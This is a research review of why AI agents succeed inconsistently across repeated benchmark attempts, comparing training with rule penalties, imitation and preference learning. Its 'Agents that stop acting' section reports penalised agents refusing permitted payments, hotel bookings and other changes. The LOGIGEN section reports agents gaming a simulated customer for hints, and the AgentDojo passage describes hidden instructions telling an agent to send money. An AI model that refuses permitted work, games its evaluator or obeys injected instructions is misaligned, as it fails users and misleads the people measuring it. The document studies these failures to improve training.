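Suppose a rule applies to 5% of tasks, and the agent breaks it on 10% of attempts at those tasks. A training step with 64 tasks and eight attempts at each has 512 attempts. About 26 of them involve the rule, and the agent breaks it in about 2.6. Yet an agent that faces such a task eight times has only a 43% chance (0.9^8) of following the rule every time.

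The table assumes that the agent makes no other mistakes.

| Tasks with the rule | Attempts at them that break it | Violations per step | Pass^8 on those tasks | Loss in overall pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2.6 | 43% | 2.8 points |
| 5% | 1% | 0.26 | 92% | 0.4 points |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.26 | 43% | 0.3 points |
| 0.05% | 10% | 0.026 | 43% | 0.03 points |

One such rule barely affects the overall score, but a long document can contain many. Ten rules like the one in the first row, each applying to different tasks, would lower an otherwise perfect agent's pass^1 to 95% and its pass^8 to 72%.

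However, 2.6 violations per step may be plenty to learn from. GRPO compares only attempts at the same task, so attempts at other tasks don't dilute the signal, and a lone violation in a group gets a strongly negative score. At a steady 10% violation rate, 1,000 steps would produce about 2,600 violations. But the rate should fall long before then, making violations as scarce as other rare failures.

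The argument works better for rules that come up very rarely in training. In the last row of the table, 300 steps would contain about eight violations. But such a rule can noticeably lower pass^8 only if it comes up far more often in the test than in training. This could happen with τ²-Bench. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks require the agent to refuse a forbidden change. An agent trained mostly on permitted requests would have had little practice at refusing.

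A rule that the agent always breaks gives no signal either, since every attempt in the group fails. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) built a task in which an agent must request access before it writes to a protected file, or the write silently does nothing. The untrained model never took the required steps, even with the rule in its instructions, and no method that relied on rewards alone taught it to. Adding a single demonstration led to perfect success on new versions of the task.

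### How many failures involve broken rules

Rabinovich and colleagues estimate that rule violations account for about 25% of airline failures. Their figures for individual models range from 12% to 22%, but it is unclear whether these are shares of failures or of all runs. If they are shares of all runs, violations account for 25% to 90% of failures, depending on the model.

Kang and colleagues separate tasks where the agent must refuse a forbidden change from tasks where it must make a permitted one. The table gives pass^1 and pass^4 for GPT-5.4 without safeguards.

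| | Must refuse | Must act |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 86.5% / 75.0% | 43.3% / 19.2% |
| Retail | 92.9% / 85.7% | 79.2% / 57.9% |
| Telecom | 72.1% / 44.2% | 18.0% / 4.2% |

Across the three domains, GPT-5.4 failed 165 tasks at least once in four attempts, and 134 of those required action. Most of its unreliability therefore doesn't come from granting forbidden requests.

An agent can also break rules while carrying out a permitted request, for example by troubleshooting a phone in the wrong order. PolicyGuide, a system by Kang and colleagues, turns the written rules into a flowchart. A separate model tracks where the conversation is on the flowchart and tells the agent the next required step. This guidance raised pass^4 from 19.3% to 61.4% in telecom and from 46.0% to 62.0% in airline, but only from 59.6% to 61.4% in retail. Failure to follow written procedures seems to explain much of the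 unreliability in telecom. But the guidance may also help an agent that just loses its place, and the experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show that a lack of training signal caused the problem.

### Penalising violations directly

A trainer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an agent breaks a rule. The reward then reflects violations that the outcome hides, and it can provide a signal even when every attempt succeeds. Suppose all eight attempts at the lamp refund end correctly, but two skip the confirmation. With outcome rewards alone, every attempt scores zero. With a penalty of 0.5 per violation, the two attempts that skip the confirmation get a reward of 0.5 and the other six get 1. The six then score +0.58 and the two score −1.73, exactly as if the two had failed. A much smaller penalty would give the same scores, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation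 of the group's rewards.

Li and Shi use a program to check each action and penalize only the words that produced a violation. They also reward the agent for complying, give it a few demonstrations at the start, and phase out these extra rewards and penalties once it follows the rules. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained on outcomes alone broke rules, such as the requirement to read a record before changing it, in nearly every attempt. The full method brought violations close to zero and kept success high. On TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. Success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the variation between runs.

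*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a formal logic to state rules about the order of actions, and uses the resulting compliance score as a reward. On new kinds of procedure, compliance rose by 17.5 points and accuracy by 38. As Yu notes, the benchmark uses artificial tools that operate on integers, so these gains may not carry over to conversations with customers.

Penalizing rule violations didn't improve on training with outcome rewards alone in airline customer service. Over 20 training iterations, the average reward of Li and Shi's 4-billion-parameter agent rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with outcome rewards alone, but from 0.10 to only 0.35 with added penalties for violations such as changing a basic-economy reservation. An attempt that makes a forbidden change already fails the final database check. The agent still had difficulty working out which of the permitted changes the customer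 wanted, and no general rule can specify that. This result counts against the idea that such agents lack signal about violations the outcome reward already covers, at least while they still fail often.

### Rules built into the training database

*LOGIGEN* makes violations both more visible and more frequent in training. Three language-model agents create the tasks:

- The Architect writes a set of business rules and converts them into database triggers, small programs that run whenever the agent tries to change a record. A trigger blocks a forbidden change and returns an error that names the rule.
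- The Set Designer creates starting records close to the limits of the rules. If a rule allows at most N bookings, for example, the customer starts with N − 1.
- The Explorer acts out a conversation between a client and a consultant to find a solution that the database accepts. The resulting records become the target for checking later attempts.

The method produced about 20,000 tasks in more than 2,000 environments. In a corporate-travel example, flights costing over $1,000 need a manager's approval. Starting near the limits addresses the rarity of violations, because many more attempts come within one action of breaking a rule.

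The reward tracks how much of the required change the agent has completed. If P is that share, from 0 to 1, the reward for a turn is

- the change in P since the previous turn, if the database accepts the action
- −λ, a fixed penalty, if the action breaks a rule.

Each turn's score is the ordinary GRPO score for the whole attempt, plus the turn's own reward if that reward is negative. So an agent that breaks a rule, recovers and succeeds still gets a lower score for the turn with the violation. In a group with six successes out of eight, each success scores +0.58, so the penalty λ would have to exceed 0.58 to make a violating turn's score negative. If all eight attempts succeed, each scores zero, so any penalty would discourage the violation.

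The penalty covers only violations the database can detect. The rules in the corporate-travel example also require the agent to get an explicit yes before every change, but a trigger on a booking table can't check whether the customer agreed.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 3,000 successful conversations, which they call a cold start. They then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a batch size of 64 and eight attempts per task. For comparison, they trained other copies by imitation alone on all 20,000 conversations. The table shows pass^1 on τ²-Bench.

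| | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, cold start | 59.1% | 44.0% | 59.1% | 53.5% |
| 8B, cold start and reinforcement learning | 79.5% | 54.7% | 81.3% | 71.8% |
| 8B, full imitation | 74.1% | 61.5% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| 32B, cold start | 65.3% | 50.8% | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| 32B, cold start and reinforcement learning | 85.1% | 64.7% | 88.6% | 79.5% |
| 32B, full imitation | 82.0% | 64.0% | 86.6% | 77.5% |

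Reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average from 62.7% to 79.5%, but imitating the full set of conversations raised it to 77.5% without any penalties. For the smaller model, full imitation did slightly better overall than reinforcement learning. On airline tasks, reinforcement learning beat full imitation by 0.7 points for the larger model and trailed it by 6.8 for the smaller one. Rabinovich and colleagues describe the airline rules as much richer than those for retail and telecom, so airline should have benefited most from reinforcement learning if missing penalties were the main problem.

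Training with the turn penalties worked better than ordinary GRPO at both model sizes, though the gain was smaller for the larger model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalising rule violations, because the method also penalises permitted actions that move the database further from its target.

The main results are averages, but the paper also shows how success falls when every attempt must succeed. In retail, the 32-billion-parameter model trained by imitation fell from 81.6% on one attempt (k = 1) to 56.1% when all four attempts had to succeed (k = 4). That drop is 68% of the largest possible for its average success rate, so imitating conversations that followed the rules did not make the agent consistent. The text gives no such figures for the model trained with penalties, so it is unclear whether penalties narrow the gap.

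### Training on an agent's own violations

Yu's method shows an agent its own violations as examples of what to avoid. The main experiment uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in data that an agent reads, such as an email that tells it to send money. Yu wrote a page of rules for each of three areas (banking, travel and office work), and a compiler turned them into automatic checks. One banking rule forbids payments to anyone the user hasn't named and who isn't in the account history. Training then works as follows:

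1. The agent, Qwen3-8B, attempts each training task several times, and the checker marks every forbidden action.
2. The agent learns to imitate attempts that succeeded without a violation.
3. Yu pairs clean successes with violating attempts at the same task, cutting each violating attempt off just after its first forbidden action.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for learning from pairs, makes the clean attempt more probable relative to the violating one.

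For comparison, Yu also paired the clean successes with other kinds of failed attempt. The results are for new user tasks under attack.

| Training | Attempts with a violation | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Imitation of all successes | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Imitation of clean successes | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Then pairs with violation-free failures | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
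| Then pairs with any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Then pairs with violating attempts | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

Removing violations from the examples that the agent imitated made little difference, since only 71 of 570 successful attempts contained one, but showing the agent violations to avoid had a large effect. About 55% of the attempts in the "any failures" condition contained a violation, and its result falls between those of the other two kinds of pair. In a single run, cutting the violating attempts at the forbidden action left 9.2% of attempts with a violation, compared with 16.9% when Yu cut them at a random turn.

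Training on just 28 pairs reduced violations from 29.5% to 17.3%. In the earlier example of a rule that applies to 5% of tasks, the agent would produce 28 violations in about 11 training steps, so a shortage of examples seems unlikely to explain a persistently high violation rate. Reducing a rate from 10% to 1% may be harder. Training only on banking and travel also reduced the agent's violations in office tasks, from 34.8% to 16.7%, so learning common rules may help an agent learn rarer ones that resemble them.

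The method failed on τ²-Bench's airline tasks. Yu found that 95% to 99% of the successful attempts checked there were already free of violations, so filtering successes for violations added almost nothing. The violating attempts used for contrast consisted largely of the kinds of database change the tasks require. After preference training, the agent made no database changes in 60 conversations, and its pass^1 fell from 40.0% to 31.7%.

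### Agents that stop acting

Penalties can teach an agent to do nothing, because it can avoid the penalty for forbidden refunds by issuing no refunds at all. When Li and Shi trained a theorem-proving model with a penalty for errors and no reward for success, its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs. On airline tasks, penalties based on general rules, such as confirming before making a change, led the agent to stop making changes within a few training iterations.

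Counting productive actions can reveal whether an agent breaks fewer rules only because it does less. In Li and Shi's command-line test, the agent with penalties took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with about four for the agent without them, so its cleaner record didn't come from inaction. Yu also measured success on the AgentDojo tasks that require a change. The overall rate hardly moved, from 21.5% to 21.1%, but such totals can hide large differences between domains. In one run, success on these tasks rose from 12.9% to 23.7% in office work and fell from 64.3% to zero in travel.

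Yu traces some of this avoidance to the training examples. In banking, the agent never saw an approved use of the tool for sending money, partly because the checker wrongly refused a payment the user had requested. After training, the agent's permitted payments on new tasks fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts. Yu recommends running the checker on the untrained agent's attempts before training starts, to find legitimate actions that the checker would refuse.

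A more direct test uses pairs of matching situations, with the same kind of action permitted in one and forbidden in the other. In 41 such pairs, training cut forbidden actions from 56.1% to zero, while permitted ones rose from 19.5% to 24.4%. The agent learned to distinguish the two for payments and emails, but it refused every hotel reservation and calendar entry, including the permitted ones.

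Overall pass^k can hide excessive caution or even reward it. In Kang and colleagues' airline test, ToolGuard blocked forbidden actions at runtime. It raised pass^1 from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks that required a refusal and cut it from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks that required action. Overall pass^1 fell from 64.0% to 57.5%, yet pass^4 rose from 46.0% to 52.0%. If the 24 refusal tasks required only leaving the database unchanged, an agent that never changed it would score 48% at every k, two points above the pass^4 of GPT-5.4 without safeguards.

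## Where the explanations predict different failures

Any of the four explanations could account for a low pass^k, but each predicts a different pattern of failures. The low score could also come from a flaw in the test rather than in the agent.

| Explanation | Where pass^k is lost | What goes wrong in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, with lost signal | Many tasks stuck at a p of 0.8 to 0.99 | A rare mistake that training seldom sampled |
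| Sharpening | Tasks split between always solved and never solved | The same mistake every time |
| Long episodes | Tasks with many steps | One early or irreversible step |
| Written rules | Tasks where a rule applies | A broken rule |
| Faulty tests | The same tasks for every agent | A customer's error or a wrong answer key |

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks eight times each and succeeds on 90% of attempts. If its chance of success is 90% on every task, it will get about 43 tasks right all eight times and have mixed results on the other 57. If it always solves 90 tasks and never solves the other 10, no task will have mixed results. Counting successes per task can therefore distinguish lost signal from sharpening even when the average success rate is the same.

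### Tasks solved sometimes and tasks never solved

Few papers publish these counts, but they can be calculated from pass^k and pass@k. With four attempts per task, pass^4 is the share of tasks the agent always solved, and 1 minus pass@4 is the share it never solved. The first two rows below come from training runs described earlier.

| Agent and tasks | Attempts per task | Always | Sometimes | Never |
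|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, after GRPO (Chen and colleagues' Qwen3-8B) | 4 | 10.5% | 58.8% | 30.7% |
| Airline, after outcome training (Gao and colleagues, uninformative groups dropped) | 4 | 52% | 32% | 16% |
| Household planning, smaller set, before outcome training | 10 | 61.0% | 36.0% | 3.0% |
| Household planning, larger set, before outcome training | 10 | 76.3% | 22.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-Sol, ambiguous constraints | 3 | 25.5% | 23.5% | 51.0% |
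| GLM-5.3, ambiguous constraints | 3 | 31.3% | 17.7% | 51.0% |

The household figures come from *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, in which Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write plans for simulated robots. These figures are only a baseline, measured after the model had learned by imitating a larger one but before it was trained on outcomes. Outcome training raised its average success to about 94% on the smaller set and 96% on the larger, but the paper doesn't report the split after that training.

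The last two rows come from *AM-Bench* (2026), which gives agents incomplete or ambiguous requests. Both models solved 49.0% of cases at least once, but GLM-5.3 had more cases that it solved on every attempt.

In both customer-service runs, about half the failures (51% in telecom and 46% in airline) were on tasks the agent sometimes solved, and the rest were on tasks it never solved. Complete sharpening would leave no tasks that the agent solves only sometimes, so it doesn't describe either agent.

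Lost signal doesn't fit these two agents well either. If an agent makes four attempts at each of many tasks, its success rate on the tasks with mixed results will average 66% when p is 0.8 and 71% when p is 0.9. The telecom agent averaged 45% on its mixed tasks and the airline agent 58%, so many of those tasks must have had a p well below 0.8, where training would include plenty of failures.

### How training changes the counts

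The clearest before-and-after counts come from Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model on Countdown. The model could call a calculator and made 16 attempts at each of 1,024 new puzzles. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's pass@k results.

| | pass^1 | Never solved in 16 attempts | Average success on the rest | pass^2 |
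|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before outcome training | 35.8% | 26.3% | 49% | 22.7% |
| After RLOO | 56.6% | 26.0% | 76% | 50.4% |
| After DAPO | 66.0% | 23.4% | 86% | 61.9% |

Training made the model much more reliable on puzzles it already solved sometimes, but barely reduced the share it never solved. The gap between pass^1 and pass^2 fell from 57% of the largest possible gap to 18% after DAPO. Xu and Wang's plots show the same pattern, with training mainly increasing the number of puzzles solved on all 16 attempts. Sharpening predicts roughly this result, although the never-solved puzzles could also remain because groups of all-wrong attempts provide no training signal.

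This pattern also appears in business tasks, though less completely. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 507 tasks in areas such as retail and banking support. Average success rose from about 52% to 61%. The share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed, so the model mainly got better at tasks it could already solve.

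The success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of the smaller changes are probably due to chance. For a task with a p of 0.5, the difference in success rate between two sets of 20 attempts has a standard error of 16 percentage points. On 164 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero.

Only 35 tasks had no successes before or after training, and they account for less than a fifth of the trained model's failures. The trained model may also have failed every attempt at some tasks that were sometimes solved before training, but most of its remaining failures were probably on tasks it could sometimes solve.

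### Failures that repeat

Some agents repeat the same mistake when they fix software. One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns Astropy, an astronomy library that silently converts a certain kind of array when a user adds it to a table. The right fix is to remove the conversion, but Claude kept it and added a warning on all five attempts. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way five times.

Such failures made up 68% of GPT-5's total on a sample of 50 of these tasks. It succeeded on 44% of attempts overall and failed all five attempts on 19 of the tasks. On the other 31 tasks it succeeded 72% of the time, so it also had many intermittent failures.

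Weaker agents can fail most of a test's tasks on every attempt. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* reports that Qwen2.5-7B solved one of τ²-Bench's 50 airline tasks in every run, 31 in none, and the other 18 in only some. The agent's actions were about as consistent from run to run on the tasks it never solved as on those with mixed results.

A task that always fails lowers pass^1 and pass^k by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the consistency gap. If the agent always mishandles returns of sale items, the shop can send those requests to a person. But it can't pick out a lamp refund that goes wrong one time in four, because nothing about the request marks it as risky.

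### One bad step or one kind of task

The long-episode explanation predicts that correcting a single decision should rescue many failed attempts. Sahu and Pandey (2026) tested this in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*. Their 35-billion-parameter agent operates copies of real websites by looking at the screen and clicking. They found the step where the agent went wrong on each site and trained it on the missing action.

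| Site | Missing action | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn copy | Typing a note before sending a connection request | 0 of 15 | 8 of 20 |
| Fiverr copy | Stopping after placing the order | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Shopify copy | Filling in the merchant's name | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

On the LinkedIn copy, every attempt had failed at the same step, where the agent pressed "Send" on an empty note, apparently acting as if it had already typed one. On the Shopify copy, the form needed several fields, so fixing one wasn't enough. On the Fiverr copy, the agent had sometimes placed an extra order in earlier runs, but all its failures in this test were unfinished checkouts. A single bad step therefore fully explains some failures but hardly explains others. The training relied on a stronger model's corrections, so these results show where the failures came from but not what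 outcome rewards alone would fix.

Attempts at the same task can also diverge early. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles. The models took 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs. The Llama model's runs first diverged at the second step on about half the questions. Accuracy was 82% to 87% when the runs followed at most two different sequences and 41% to 65% when they followed four or more.

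Early divergence fits the long-episode explanation but doesn't prove it, because an agent that searches for a different article first hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A stronger test would rerun failed attempts from each step to find the point after which success became unlikely. Combined with the finding by Zhu and colleagues that training improves recovery more than it improves ordinary steps, the results would show whether the remaining failures come from steps the agent can't undo.

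The written-rules explanation predicts that failures will cluster, but so do other explanations. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests agents on office software, using up to ten different versions of each type of task. Success on every version is not the same as pass^k, because the versions differ. Agents that worked through a command line got all ten versions right for 69.4% of task types that involved ordering from a catalogue and 55.0% of those that involved creating a form. The figure was zero for every category that required reading or calculating a value shown on the screen.

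Reading a number correctly doesn't depend on obeying rules. If an agent's failures clustered on rule-bound tasks, that would support the explanation only if the agent failed less often on equally long tasks without a rule. The earlier results for GPT-5.4 weigh against the explanation, since most of the tasks it handled unreliably required action rather than refusal.

### Whether the test causes the failures

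On the rival view, these patterns reflect the test as much as the agent. A simulated customer who gives the wrong order number can ruin an attempt that the agent handled well. A wrong answer key will cause a correct result to fail. If enough attempts go wrong this way, no reward can bring pass^k close to 100%.

The best evidence for this view comes from the airline tasks of the original τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 tasks, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* describes the defects in those tasks, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory rules and ambiguous descriptions. The most accurate of 13 agents succeeded on 58.8% of attempts across all 50 tasks, while the highest success rate on the remaining 26 was 83.1%. The removed tasks may also have been harder, so the defects may not explain the whole difference.

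If no agent could pass the 24 defective tasks, pass^k could never exceed 52%. Four of the agents succeeded on more than 52% of attempts, so some of those tasks are passable. A wrong answer key that makes an agent fail every time adds nothing to the consistency gap, but an ambiguous description can widen it, because the agent may guess the intended meaning on some attempts and miss it on others.

*AM-Bench* shows how common this guessing can be. GLM-5.3 succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 18% of cases with ambiguous constraints and 41% of cases with ambiguous goals. DS-Flash had mixed results in 36.5% of the cases with ambiguous goals. It solved slightly fewer of these cases than GLM-5.3 at least once in three attempts, but more of them in all three (15.1% against 11.5%).

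Still, faulty tests can't explain most of the shortfall for many agents. In Chen and colleagues' retail tests, GPT-5.1's average pass^k was 23 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6's, although both agents faced the same tasks and the same kind of simulated customer. At least 23 points of GPT-5.1's shortfall must therefore come from how it handled those tasks and customers.

Simulated users' errors also seem to limit scores less than their measured frequency suggests. Serious errors occurred in 12% of retail conversations, so if every one caused the task to fail, pass^1 could not exceed 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 91.2%, so either the errors were rarer in those tests or the agent often recovered from them.

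Agents' results also vary when there is no customer. Mehta's question-answering runs had no customer, and neither did Sahu and Pandey's website tasks, where every attempt began from an identical copy of the site. The trained agent still succeeded on only 8 of 20 attempts at the LinkedIn task. This variation must come from the model or the computers running it.

The server running the model can greatly affect test results. At one stage, Sahu and Pandey ran two sets of five attempts with identical settings, and all five succeeded in the first set but none did in the second. The server had been reloading the model before every attempt, and the results became stable once it kept the model loaded. Someone who saw only the second set would have blamed the training for the failures.

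An agent's tools also affect how consistently it succeeds. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, command-line and web-browsing agents had similar average success rates. With GPT-5.4, however, the command-line agent got all ten versions right for 45.5% of task types, compared with 15.2% for the web agent. The web agent did better on this measure with the two Claude models tested, so neither kind of tool is more consistent in general.

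### Training with a predictable customer

Making the simulated customer more predictable removes some noise from training, but the agent may learn to depend on that customer's habits. *LOGIGEN* tests this in an experiment separate from its work on penalties for broken rules. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The customer's temperature was 0.1 in one run, which made its replies nearly the same each time, and 1.0 in the other, which made them more varied.

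The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster than the agent trained with the varied customer. Its scores stayed high in tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its retail score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The other agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook those of the first agent.

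The researchers call this user-simulator hacking. They suggest the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from one model. For example, the shop's agent might learn that a certain question always makes the simulated customer state the order number, and then do badly with real customers who answer differently.

The paper shows these results only as curves of average scores, so the effect on pass^k is unknown. But a pass^k measured with the customer used in training could overstate how consistent an agent will be with other people. *LOGIGEN*'s main results used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer in both training and testing, though at the higher temperature. Its table of competing models includes scores with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro as the customer, which makes small differences between those models hard to interpret.

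Some sources of failure are within reach of training and others aren't:

| Source of failure | What training can do |
|---|---|
| The agent's own choices | Remove it, if the right choice is learnable and the reward detects the mistake |
| A customer who is vague or leaves out details | Reduce it, by teaching the agent to ask |
| A customer who contradicts its own instructions | Little, unless the contradiction shows in the conversation |
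| An ambiguous task | Reduce it where the agent can ask for clarification |
| A wrong answer key | Nothing useful, since only the wrong behaviour earns the reward |
| Rounding in the computer's arithmetic | Reduce its effect, by putting the right choice far ahead of the others |
| A fault in the server | Nothing |

Training on faulty tasks can also do harm. When a wrong answer key gives correct attempts a reward of 0, any attempt that happens to match the key gets a large positive score. Faulty simulated customers did similar harm in Gao and colleagues' telecom runs. Repairing the tasks and the simulated user is therefore part of making training work as well as measuring its result.

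### How many attempts the tests need

Most of the published figures rest on four attempts per task, which is too few to show whether an agent's success probability p on a given task is 0.9 or 0.99. The agent succeeds on all four attempts 66% of the time if p is 0.9 (0.9^4) and 96% of the time if p is 0.99. Four successes in a row are only about one and a half times as likely at the higher p, but pass^8 is more than twice as high.

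More attempts help, but the tester also has to allow for a few failures. The table shows how often different rules would misclassify a task. Each rule classifies a task as 0.99 if the agent fails no more than the allowed number of times.

| Attempts | Failures allowed | A 0.9 task passes as 0.99 | A 0.99 task is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 66% | 4% |
| 8 | 0 | 43% | 8% |
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 25% |
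| 46 | 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 2% |

Keeping both kinds of error at or below 5% takes 61 attempts per task, or 6,954 conversations instead of 456 for the 114 telecom tasks. Distinguishing 0.99 from 0.999 takes about ten times as many.

Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when an agent succeeds on every attempt, although this doesn't prove that p, its probability of success per attempt, is 1. An agent with a p of 0.95 would have a 36% chance of succeeding on all of 20 attempts.

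Four attempts per task are more useful for describing a whole test than for judging single tasks. They easily distinguish an agent with a 0.9 chance of solving each task from one that always solves the same 90% of tasks, because pass^4 is 66% for the first and 90% for the second.

Sampling noise hides subtler differences. Suppose p is 0.99 for half the tasks and 0.81 for the other half. The average is again 0.9, and pass^4 is 70%, only four points higher than if p were 0.9 for every task. With 100 tasks and four attempts at each, the standard error of pass^4 is nearly five points. The difference still matters, because only half the tasks in the mixed set need more training.

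Published totals can hide larger differences too. After outcome training, the telecom scores of Gao and colleagues' largest model work out at about 32 failures spread over 21 tasks. Two very different agents would produce roughly those numbers:

- One never solves 3 of the 114 tasks, has a p of 0.93 on 71, and always solves the other 40.
- The other has a p of 0.72 on 29 tasks and always solves the other 85.

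The first would have a few stuck tasks, as sharpening predicts, and many nearly solved ones, as lost signal predicts, while the second would have neither. Publishing the number of successes on each task would make it much easier to tell the two apart and would require no extra testing.

Extra attempts can't make up for a small number of tasks when the aim is to predict performance on new ones. In Milletarì and Kundu's framework, a test with M tasks and N attempts at each estimates average success with a variance of

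(V + W/N) / M

V is the variance of p between tasks, and W is the consistency gap at k = 2. More attempts per task shrink only the second term. If p has a standard deviation of 0.3 between tasks, a 50-task airline test has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, however often the agent repeats each task.

Comparing two rewards also requires repeating the training itself. Sahu and Pandey trained their agent ten times to click a filter on a copy of the job site Indeed. In about 60% of runs the agent clicked the filter on roughly 80% of the test screens, and in the rest it clicked it on roughly 9%. A test for two clusters gave a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold. This split is between training runs, so it doesn't show that a single agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

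Sahu and Pandey then separated the causes of this variation by training on three batches of data with eight random seeds each. On the hardest of three skills, the choice of data accounted for 48% of the variance, compared with about 16% to 22% on the two easier ones. The random seed accounted for at most 10%, and most of the rest was unexplained variation between runs. Testing the same trained agent twice on the same screens added almost no variance, but this test measured single actions, not complete attempts.

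With that much variation, a real improvement of 7.7 points would look like a decline in 33% to 44% of comparisons between single training runs. Distinguishing two methods that differ by 18 points would take about 46 training runs of each. Customer-service training may vary less, but most published pass^k comparisons use one run per method.
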